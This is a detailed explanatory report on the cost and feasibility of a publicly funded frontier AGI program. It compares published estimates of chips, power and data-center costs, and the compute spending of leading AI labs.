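# The cost and feasibility of a publicly funded frontier AGI program

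## What would a publicly funded frontier AGI program be?

A publicly funded frontier AGI program would be a government effort to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) at or beyond the level of the leading companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. A frontier model is about as capable as the best at the time, so the standard, currently set by private companies, keeps rising. Five of the largest developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power exists and who uses it. In this report, a "state program" means any such effort that a government pays for, whoever owns the machines.

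Nobody knows how much computing power AGI would take. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists ways a US national project could fail, two of which affect cost: current methods might never reach human level, or further progress might need more computing power than the United States owns. (Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think such a project is too dangerous to attempt.) A cost estimate can therefore cover only the nearer goal of matching or passing the AI companies.

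### What the maker of a frontier model pays for

Frontier AI runs on specialized chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The largest data centers hold the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of these chips. Their owners also pay for land, buildings, cooling and a power supply big enough for a city. People in the industry call the resulting computing capacity "compute".

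Most of the work on a new model comes before the final training run that produces it. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data, and train models that they never release. After the final run, for as long as people use the model, the company must also pay to run it for them, which engineers call inference.

When people quote the cost of "training a model", they usually mean the final run, which is a small part of the compute cost of developing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research and development compute at around $5 billion in 2024, of which roughly a tenth went to the final runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but they put the compute cost of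 developing a model at somewhere between four and ten times that of the final run, so a government that budgeted only for the final run would run out of money early.

Salaries are an additional cost. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else, which makes compute about 70% of the total. Epoch calls these estimates somewhat speculative, and the amounts are already far out of date, though the proportions may not be. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

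That breakdown has no separate lines for chips, buildings and power because Anthropic, like OpenAI, mostly rents its computing capacity. The owners, chiefly the very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers, pay the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) and recover it through the rent. Adding Amazon's capital expenditure to Anthropic's operating costs can therefore count the same chips twice.

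A government might not need to pay for as much inference as a company does. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving around a billion users, and a state program with no consumer product could leave out much of the serving. But it would also have no revenue from customers, so taxpayers would have to cover the whole bill. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion of compute costs.

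### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Discussions of cost often use three units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is measured by the total FLOP used. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. H100-equivalents measure a mixed stock of chips by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI counts one H100 as 1,979 trillion operations per second, its peak speed with 8-bit numbers. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and builders now measure the largest data centers in gigawatts.

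OpenAI's fleet shows how all three are related. The company disclosed about 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they fall well short of their peak speed; *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that a large training run achieves 40% of it. If OpenAI had used the whole fleet for one run at that rate, 1.7 million chips with a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second would have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), more than 500 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

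No company would really do this, since it would have to cut off its users and stop every experiment. But the example also leads to a price, through a formula that Denain and Wu use:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The terms before the last multiplication sign give the number of chip-hours, here about 4 billion. Denain and Wu assume a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2.00, the imaginary run costs about $8 billion.

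Converting gigawatts into computing power or cost is less exact than this suggests. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's fleet drew on about 0.2 GW for 103,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 2 kilowatts each. Two years later it drew on about 1.1 kilowatts each, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A gigawatt of data center built in 2027 should therefore hold more computing power than one built in 2025, and will probably cost a different amount.

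A gigawatt can refer to the power for the computing hardware alone or for the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) counts only the hardware and puts the biggest site it tracks, a campus at New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1.04 GW in November 2026. For comparison, San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average. To get the whole facility's demand, including cooling, Epoch multiplies the hardware figure by about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators.

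### Three forms a state program could take

A government could build and own the capacity, contract with companies for it, or take over existing laboratories. Barnett and Scher list much the same options for the United States: an independent government project, a public-private partnership, or nationalization of domestic developers.

A government that builds its own program buys the chips, finds the sites and hires the researchers. It pays most of the money early and owns assets that lose value quickly (Berg and Ho write chips off over four years). It also starts without the know-how that the companies gained from their experiments. It is unclear how much of that experimentation a newcomer can skip. In principle, a follower can learn from the leaders' publications or the outputs of their models, and spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern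 at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, the two Chinese companies they studied.

Under a contract, companies supply computing capacity or finished models, and the government pays over time. Anthropic, for example, rents cloud computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has signed for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 on chips that SpaceX owns. In a newer arrangement, outside partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases what it needs for $125.2 billion over five years. In principle, a government agency could sign any of these deals.

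Taking over a laboratory would bring in its staff, models and know-how at once, but it might bring in few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a government that nationalized either would get leases and would have to decide what to do about the obligations. Anthropic's obligations come to between $542 billion and $567 billion. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous fleets of chips, but those fleets also serve the parents' other businesses. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), for example, advocates a takeover, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) firmly opposes one.

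A real program could well combine these forms or change from one to another. For example, Barnett and Scher ask how a partnership might turn into full nationalization.

### The 2024 recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, made the cost question concrete with a proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All twelve members approved the report, which was published that November. Its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

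The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority, with funding to match, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give AI-related items a "DX rating", the top grade of rated order. US suppliers must by law accept rated orders and fill them ahead of unrated ones. Despite the name, this is a contracting program in the terms used above, whereas the original Manhattan Project built and owned its plants.

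The Commission did not name a sum, and its definition of AGI does not help in estimating one because it sets two different standards. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and says they would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard well before the second.

Others have since disputed what the program should include. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose an open, civilian-led program modeled on the Apollo moon program instead. It would also pay for public education, safety research, a national data infrastructure and new power plants. That is more than a laboratory and its data centers, so two cost estimates for "an AGI program" may not cover the same things.

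### Affording, funding and obtaining

US federal money reaches a program in three stages. An authorization is a law that permits a program and may set a spending ceiling, but provides no money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit public money. An outlay is money the government has paid out.

The amounts authorized, appropriated and spent can differ widely. Congress might authorize up to $300 billion for a program and appropriate $60 billion for its first year, and the agency might pay out $15 billion by the end of that year because most of the chips have not arrived. A reporter could honestly give any of the three figures as the size of the program.

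The feasibility of a state program depends on three separate questions, which people often conflate. The first is whether the country can afford it, which depends on the size of the economy and on what else the same workers, factories and power plants would have produced. The second is whether the government can raise the money, which depends on votes, budget rules and lenders. A rich country can easily fail to fund something it could afford. The third is whether the money can buy the inputs in time, which depends on chipmakers, builders and electric utilities that may have sold their output years ahead.

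The Commission's proposal touches on the second question with its request for funding and the third with its priority rating, but it does not address the first. Berg and Ho start their estimate from the shares of national income that the Manhattan Project and Apollo took. They assume ample investment and political support to focus on physical limits, which is reasonable for studying chips and power but does not establish whether Congress would pay.

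Funding does not guarantee enough compute. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers, but it still warned investors in October 2026 that the market was "intensely competitive" and that it might not secure enough compute. Its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build AI and could serve their own needs first. A government without special legal powers would face the same competition for compute.

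The hard part of that third question is "in time", because the largest data centers keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, if a program took 21 months to get from its first appropriation to a working site, the largest data center would by then have eight times the capacity of the largest one at the start. The trend rests on only ten observations, and Epoch expects it to pause. It foresees no site meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the old pace by early 2028.

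## What have analysts estimated it would cost, and on what assumptions?

The US-China Commission did not estimate the cost of the AGI program it proposed, so the figures come from outside government. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter article about the proposal, put the commitment at "conceivably hundreds of billions of dollars" over a few years. More detailed estimates run from about €30 billion to over $1 trillion. None of them is a price for AGI itself. Some analysts pick a budget and work out what it would buy. Others extend a trend in data center size and estimate what the result would cost, and one European team priced a computing fleet big enough to compete with the leading companies.

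### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

Berg and Ho start from a budget. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA took about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo program, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho suppose that the government spends the larger sum every year for three years, $732 billion in all, and then puts every chip to work on a single training run lasting 100 days:

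0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

- **0.8** is the share of the budget that goes on hardware.
- **1 + 1.3 + 1.3²** adds up three annual purchases. Each year a dollar buys 30% more computing power than the year before, so the three purchases together come to 3.99 times the first.
- **2.2 × 10¹⁰** is what a dollar buys in the form of an Nvidia H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do about 990 trillion such operations a second, so this implies a price of roughly $45,000 per chip.
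- **8.64 million seconds** is 100 days.
- **0.4** is utilization, the same 40% as in the OpenAI example. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, gives 35% to 45% for well-optimized models.
- **2** allows for 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so the estimate changes in proportion to each one. With spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the same formula gives 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the run also needed 16-bit arithmetic throughout.

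Berg and Ho's $244 billion is an assumption, based on what the country once spent on a different project. The $732 billion covers more than the training run. It would buy about 17 million H100-equivalents, and if they last four years, a 100-day run would use about 7% of their lifespan, or $40 billion of the $586 billion spent on hardware. The program could use the chips the rest of the time for experiments, further models or inference.

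Berg and Ho also estimate the supply of AI hardware by projecting Nvidia's sales. They value the hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion after depreciation and expect about $230 billion a year to be added, assuming the US share of the world's AI computing power holds steady. They calculate that a national project that took over all of this hardware would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for a 100-day training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

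That last number is hard to reproduce. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, as in the budget formula, 27 million chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would take 65% utilization, well above what Smolaks reports. The discrepancy matters little, because Berg and Ho's headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times what they estimate for Grok 3, the largest model they knew of in July 2025.

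The two calculations agree fairly well, but they describe different projects. In one, the government spends $244 billion a year, while in the other it takes control of essentially every AI chip in the country. The figures are close because an Apollo-sized budget happens to be about what all US buyers together were on course to spend. If the government spent that much on top of everyone else, US demand would roughly double, and chips probably wouldn't still cost $45,000 each. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out such price effects.

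Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan, which might be what prompts a national project, could cut off Nvidia's supply of chips. They add that big training runs need smaller trial runs first, which more money can't easily speed up. GPT-4.5, for example, took OpenAI longer and needed far more work than expected, and Berg and Ho's project would involve a much larger single increase in training compute than GPT-4.5 did.

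They also estimate that bringing existing US computing power under one organization, without buying more, would give the largest training project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. They think this would bring progress in scaling forward by about a year, compared with about two years for the full program.

The full program can no longer meet their date, because it needed three years of spending before the end of 2027 and no such spending has begun. If it started two years late, the same $732 billion would buy 1.69 times as much computing power on their 30% trend, enough for about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But the companies it was meant to overtake would also have had those two years.

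### How much power would the chips draw?

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, somewhat more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. They conclude from this that chips would hold the project back before electricity did, but the 7.4 GW estimate looks much too low.

Berg and Ho start from a server containing eight H100s, rated at 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, 27 million chips would need about 38 GW, including the 10% they add for cooling and other overhead. Newer chips do more work per watt, and they assume an improvement of 40% a year. At that pace, the fivefold improvement needed to bring 38 GW down to 7.4 would take nearly five years, but the project buys its chips over three. The rest of the reduction must come from the utilization factor of 0.4 that their footnote also includes. Without it, the demand is 7.4 ÷ 0.4, or about 18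 GW.

The 0.4 belongs in the FLOP formula, where it is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that gets done, not the share of time the chip is on. A chip waiting for data still draws power, as do the memory, network links and fans around it.

Measurements support this. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, trained models on one of these eight-chip servers at Brookhaven National Laboratory and found that its power draw peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rating. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, added published data from runs on up to 64 servers. The most demanding jobs averaged 76% of the rating, and an idle server drew 1.8 kilowatts. If power fell in proportion to utilization, a server at 0.4 utilization would draw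 4.1 kilowatts. The lowest average in their data was 4.6 kilowatts, for a small image classifier that kept the chips waiting on memory, and the language models averaged between 5.9 and 7.8 kilowatts.

Taking 76% of 18.5 GW gives 14 GW. That total allows 10% for overhead, which seems optimistic, and using Epoch AI's higher allowance of 40% brings it back up to about 18 GW. Both sets of measurements are for H100s, and newer chips may behave differently, but a range of 14 to 18 GW is easier to defend than 7.4 GW.

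Two rough checks suggest that 7.4 GW is too low. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected data centers to need about 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, including overhead. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 GW, whereas 7.4 GW would supply only 274 watts each. The second check uses Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), Stargate had a $500 billion commitment and a target of 10 GW, which works out to $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the roughly $790 billion of hardware in Berg and Ho's sales projection would correspond to nearly 16 GW.

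The correction hardly changes the cost. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 GW of new gas plants would cost about $8 billion, so even 18 GW would cost around $20 billion, a small part of a $732 billion program. The correction has more effect on whether the project could be built on one site. Berg and Ho had pointed to 8.8 GW of newly planned gas plants due in 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but fall far short of 14 GW. Their alternative was to enlarge a planned site, such as Homer City in Pennsylvania, with electricity requisitioned from nearby plants. They thought this would take about 6% of the state's generating capacity, but with the corrected figures it would take 20% to 28%.

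### The trillion-dollar cluster and other extrapolations

The best-known large estimate comes from *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster that trained GPT-4 had 10,000 H100-equivalents, drew 10 MW and cost $500 million, and he assumed that the largest clusters would keep tripling in size every year. On that assumption, the largest cluster would have 1 million H100-equivalents and draw 1 GW in 2026, then reach 10 million and 10 GW in 2028, and 100 million and 100 GW in 2030. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of US electricity production and cost more than $1 trillion.

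His $1 trillion price assumes that computing power per dollar improves by about 35% a year, but that rate, compounded over the eight years from 2022, gives a cost of about $450 billion. He called his numbers back-of-the-envelope and expected the need for new power plants to push costs up. He also thought that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, and that the trillion-dollar cluster might be for superintelligence.

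More than two years on, his spending forecast looks accurate, or if anything too low. He guessed that global AI investment would reach about $500 billion in 2026. Lightsource's *Berkeley Agentic AI Summit 2026 takeaways*, citing Reuters and Nvidia's finance chief, reports forecasts of $730 billion to $800 billion in spending by the largest technology companies alone, though some of that isn't for AI. The 1 GW site he forecast also arrived on time, at New Carlisle.

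No known training run has matched the scale of the big clusters. Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, shows the largest known run drawing just over 100 megawatts as of August 2026. Some larger runs may be missing from the data, but companies seem to have built the big clusters and then used them for many things at once. Revenue also lagged behind Aschenbrenner's sketch, which had a single company reaching $100 billion by about the middle of the year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) puts AI revenue at about $60 billion a year in the spring, even with generous accounting. The scorecard lists his prediction of a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 as still open.

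Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a project that the United States would share with its allies and with companies. His cost table goes by model generation. Clusters cost about ten times as much as the training runs they host, and each generation costs about ten times as much as the one before (in 2023 dollars):

| Generation | Cluster | Cost of cluster | Cost of training run | Size and date of run |
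|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-5" | 100,000 H100s, 0.1 GW | $1–10 billion | $0.1–1 billion | 10²⁶–10²⁷ FLOP, 2025 |
| "GPT-6" | 1 million, 1 GW | $10–100 billion | $1–10 billion | 10²⁷–10²⁸ FLOP, 2028 |
| "GPT-7" | 10–30 million, 3–8 GW | $100 billion–$1 trillion | $10–100 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2030 |
| "GPT-8" | 100 million, 100 GW | Over $1 trillion | $100 billion–$1 trillion | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, after 2030 |

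The labels stand for steps in scale, not particular products. Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield compares the cost of building and running a cluster capable of 10²⁹ FLOP to the $400 billion spent on the F-35 fighter.

Belfield's table is not independent of Aschenbrenner's, because he checked his numbers against *Situational Awareness* and both men drew on press reports of the same planned Microsoft and OpenAI supercomputer. The power figures in his "GPT-7" row have the same problem as Berg and Ho's. He allows roughly 300 watts per H100-equivalent, but an H100 chip alone can draw 700. In the next row, he allows 1,000 watts. The 1 GW clusters he projected now exist, two years before his date for the training runs they were supposed to host.

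Dean wrote his forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI research automates itself during 2027. Working from the chip supply chain, he projects that chips will get 1.35 times more efficient each year and that the industry will make 1.65 times as many, limited mainly by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. By the end of 2027, the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents, drawing about 62 GW, and would spend $1 trillion on AI data centers that year. The leading company would use 15 million of them and about 10 GW. Dean puts its 2027 compute bill at $100 billion, though his quarterly figures add up to $120 billion.

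That is the yearly cost of using the chips. Buying all 15 million at Dean's 2027 price of $15,000 each, including the data center and energy, would cost about $225 billion. The chips would also do much less training than a similar number would in Berg and Ho's project, because in late 2027 Dean's company uses only a fifth of its compute for training runs and more than a third for research experiments.

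*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was 58% to 66% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had forecast. AI Futures Project, which produced both, now expects training compute to grow more slowly. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), by someone who has followed 53 of the predictions, reports that the increases in compute are mostly behind schedule. I would not dismiss the chip forecast for a single company, though.

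OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This is roughly consistent with Dean's averages of 1 million for 2025 and 4 million for 2026, since a year-end figure should fall between the two.

### A "CERN for AI"

The only itemized budget for a public laboratory comes from Europe. The idea takes its name from the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI* (2024), a report from a Brussels think tank, asked what the European Union would need in order to compete with the leading companies on infrastructure by 2026. They settled on 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", spread over at most five campuses, at a cost of €31.5 billion over three years:

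| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 at €65,000 each |
| Network connections | €5 billion | Markup on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

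Each superchip contains two B200 chips, and on Dean's figures a B200 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so the fleet comes to about a million H100-equivalents. Staff account for only a seventh of the budget, even at salaries few public bodies could offer. Electricity is a minor item, and the stated price and load give a figure closer to €0.9 billion than €1.5 billion.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had more computing power than this laboratory would have had, so the same €31.5 billion fleet of chips would not have been competitive in 2026. A smaller fleet might still be justified, because Juijn and colleagues proposed spreading the chips over several neglected lines of research into trustworthy AI rather than copying the American companies.

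*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) kept the estimate at €30 billion to €35 billion for the first three years, with about €25 billion of it for data centers. Chips last about four years, so the laboratory would soon need money to replace them. The paper suggested licensing models and renting out spare capacity to cover part of the cost. A larger European proposal, for €100 billion over five to seven years, is also called "CERN for AI". Belfield mentions it as a proposal for AI research funding that the European Commission was reportedly considering, and it is not a costing of a particular fleet.

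### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the estimates in order of size. Figures in italics follow from the analysts' own inputs.

| Estimate | Date | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues | 2025–2028 | *1 million* | €31.5 billion over three years | 0.47 GW, before cooling | Enough to compete in 2026 |
| Dean, leading company | End of 2027 | 15 million | $100 billion a year | 10 GW | One company uses 15–20% of the world's AI chips |
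| Berg and Ho, Apollo budget | End of 2027 | *17 million* | $732 billion over three years | *9–12 GW* | 0.8% of GDP, at trend prices |
| Berg and Ho, all US chips | End of 2027 | 27 million | $99 billion of existing hardware, plus $230 billion a year | 7.4 GW; *14–18 GW* corrected | Nvidia's sales stay on trend |
| Belfield, "GPT-7" | About 2030 | 10–30 million | $100 billion–$1 trillion | 3–8 GW | Costs rise tenfold per generation |
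| Aschenbrenner | About 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | The largest cluster triples every year |

Most of the spread comes from the number of chips, which varies a hundredfold between the top and bottom rows. Cost varies only about thirtyfold because the largest clusters come last, when computing power should be cheaper.

The price of computing power is the next biggest source of disagreement. Berg and Ho's budget works out to about $42,000 per H100-equivalent over the three years, with all costs included. Dean forecasts that the price will fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027. At his prices, spending $244 billion a year would buy 38 million H100-equivalents over the three years instead of 17 million. Neither set of prices accounts for a government entering the market with a budget as large as all other buyers' combined.

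The estimates also differ in what the money covers. Dean's $100 billion covers one year of spending, Berg and Ho's $732 billion covers three years of purchases, and Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion covers building a single cluster. Only the European budget has a separate line for staff. The estimates also assume different shares of the chips go into one training run. Berg and Ho use all of them for 100 days, while Dean's company never uses more than a fraction. A government that wanted to reach Berg and Ho's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and keep experimenting during the run would need more chips than they counted, or more than 100 days.

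## What would it cost to match a leading AI company today?

The cost depends on what a government wants to match. At late-2026 prices, one training run on the scale of this year's models would cost between $70 million and $900 million. Matching a leading laboratory's whole research and training capacity would require $80 billion to $115 billion worth of data centers. Matching everything the laboratory runs, including the chips that serve its users, would require about twice that. A government could rent the chips for a single run, but the two larger estimates are based on the price of a gigawatt of data center capacity.

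### What a gigawatt costs to build

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, as of May 2026. The gigawatt includes only the power for the computing hardware, and the estimate assumes that a US hyperscaler owns the site and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 systems.

The split between hardware and everything else follows from the model's other figures. Epoch AI turns capital costs into yearly ones by multiplying servers and networking by 0.24 and the facility by 0.13, factors that cover both wear and the return investors expect. The yearly total is $8.5 billion. Running the site takes $0.9 billion of that, which leaves $7.6 billion for capital:

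0.24 × hardware + 0.13 × ($38 billion − hardware) = $7.6 billion

The hardware costs about $24 billion and the facility about $14 billion. Servers make up 60% of the yearly total, or $5.1 billion, and dividing by 0.24 gives $21 billion up front. The table separates the power equipment from the rest of the facility using percentages from the research firm Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the whole budget, transformers for 5% and backup power for 4%.

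| Part of a 1 GW data center | Approximate cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | $21 billion | 55% |
| Networking | $3 billion | 8% |
| Buildings, cooling, land and other equipment | $8 billion | 21% |
| On-site power equipment | $6 billion | 15% |
| Total | $38 billion | |

Rounding in the published inputs could move a couple of billion dollars between rows. The total excludes power plants because Epoch assumes the site buys electricity from the grid. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) cites a McKinsey figure of $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt for generation and transmission, so a government that had to build its own supply would pay less than a tenth more.

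Other evidence points to a somewhat higher price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave an earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including the same $14 billion for everything except the hardware. Recent loans for Anthropic's data centers, described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), add up to about $45 billion per gigawatt. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google TPU systems that draw just over 1 GW, and developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build space for 1.43 GW, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The comparison is rough because the developers may also have put in their own money and the TPU systems draw more than a gigawatt. The building loans also range from $7.7 billion per gigawatt at a site called Abernathy to $13.3 billion at two others.

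### What it costs to run for a year

A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs about $730 million at Epoch's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. That price is an average for industrial customers, weighted toward the states with the most data center projects. Epoch estimates a lower cost of about $590 million because it assumes that the hardware draws 71% of its maximum power on average and that cooling and other overhead add 14% to that.

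| Yearly cost of 1 GW | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of servers and networking | $4.0–6.1 billion | $24 billion over six years or four |
| Depreciation of the facility | $0.9 billion | $14 billion over an assumed 15 years |
| Electricity | $0.7 billion | 8.76 TWh at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Site staff, maintenance, water and taxes | $0.3 billion | Rest of Epoch's operating costs |
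| Total | $6.0–8.0 billion | |

Servers and networking account for two-thirds to three-quarters of the total cost. Doubling the price of electricity would add $0.7 billion to the yearly bill, while replacing the hardware every four years instead of six would add $2 billion. The cost therefore depends much more on how long the chips stay useful than on the price of electricity, although a site without power is worth very little however cheap electricity is.

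Epoch's yearly figure is higher, at $8.5 billion, mainly because it includes the return on capital, which this table leaves out. Epoch's figure rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. If a government borrows more cheaply than a company, its yearly cost would fall between the table's figure and Epoch's.

The table counts only the staff who look after the site, not researchers. The number of researchers depends more on the laboratory's ambitions than on its power capacity. The 3,000 people in the European budget would cost €1.5 billion a year, less than a third of the cost of one gigawatt.

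### What the leading companies spend

Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus gives the best public figures for any AI laboratory. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), and more than that in the third quarter alone. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts third-quarter spending at an annualized rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

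Part of that jump came from buying compute late. About $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill went on short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than the company's multiyear contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A state program that needed chips quickly would probably pay a similar premium. Anthropic has also kept signing longer contracts. Rijo reports about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases in the amended prospectus, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

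Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025, averaging about 1.25 GW, so it paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt for the year. Outside forecasts that it will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026 imply about the same rate for 2026. That rate is about 50% higher than Epoch's figure of $8.5 billion for an owner. Part of the difference is presumably the cloud companies' profit, and part may come from OpenAI's older chips and from differences in how people count gigawatts.

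Despite their spending, the leading laboratories appear to use less than half of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Its later median estimates give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together these make 6.1 million, or about 38% of the 16 million Epoch thinks were running at the time. The uncertainty is large, especially for DeepMind, which could have had between 1.0 million and 2.5 million.

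A government could have matched OpenAI at the end of 2025 with about a ninth of the world's working AI chips. It would have had to get most of them from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which owned 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI.

### The bill for each target

For a single training run, the rental formula from earlier gives the price directly. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the size of GPT-4's, costs:

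10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) × $2.00 ≈ $70 million

The run would use about 15,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, less than 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The top of the range is for a run ten times larger, at $2.60 per GPU-hour. We used that price because Epoch reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% this year.

OpenAI's roughly even split between research and serving users in 2025 is a reasonable guide to the cost of research and training capacity. Half of its $50 billion budget for 2026 is $25 billion. Anthropic put about 60% of its compute spending into research and training in 2025, and 60% of its current annual rate is $24 billion. The two figures are close, but both depend on last year's proportions still holding, and customer demand has grown very quickly since then.

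Epoch cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW of capacity by the end of 2026. In the table, full parity means matching that capacity and research parity means half of it.

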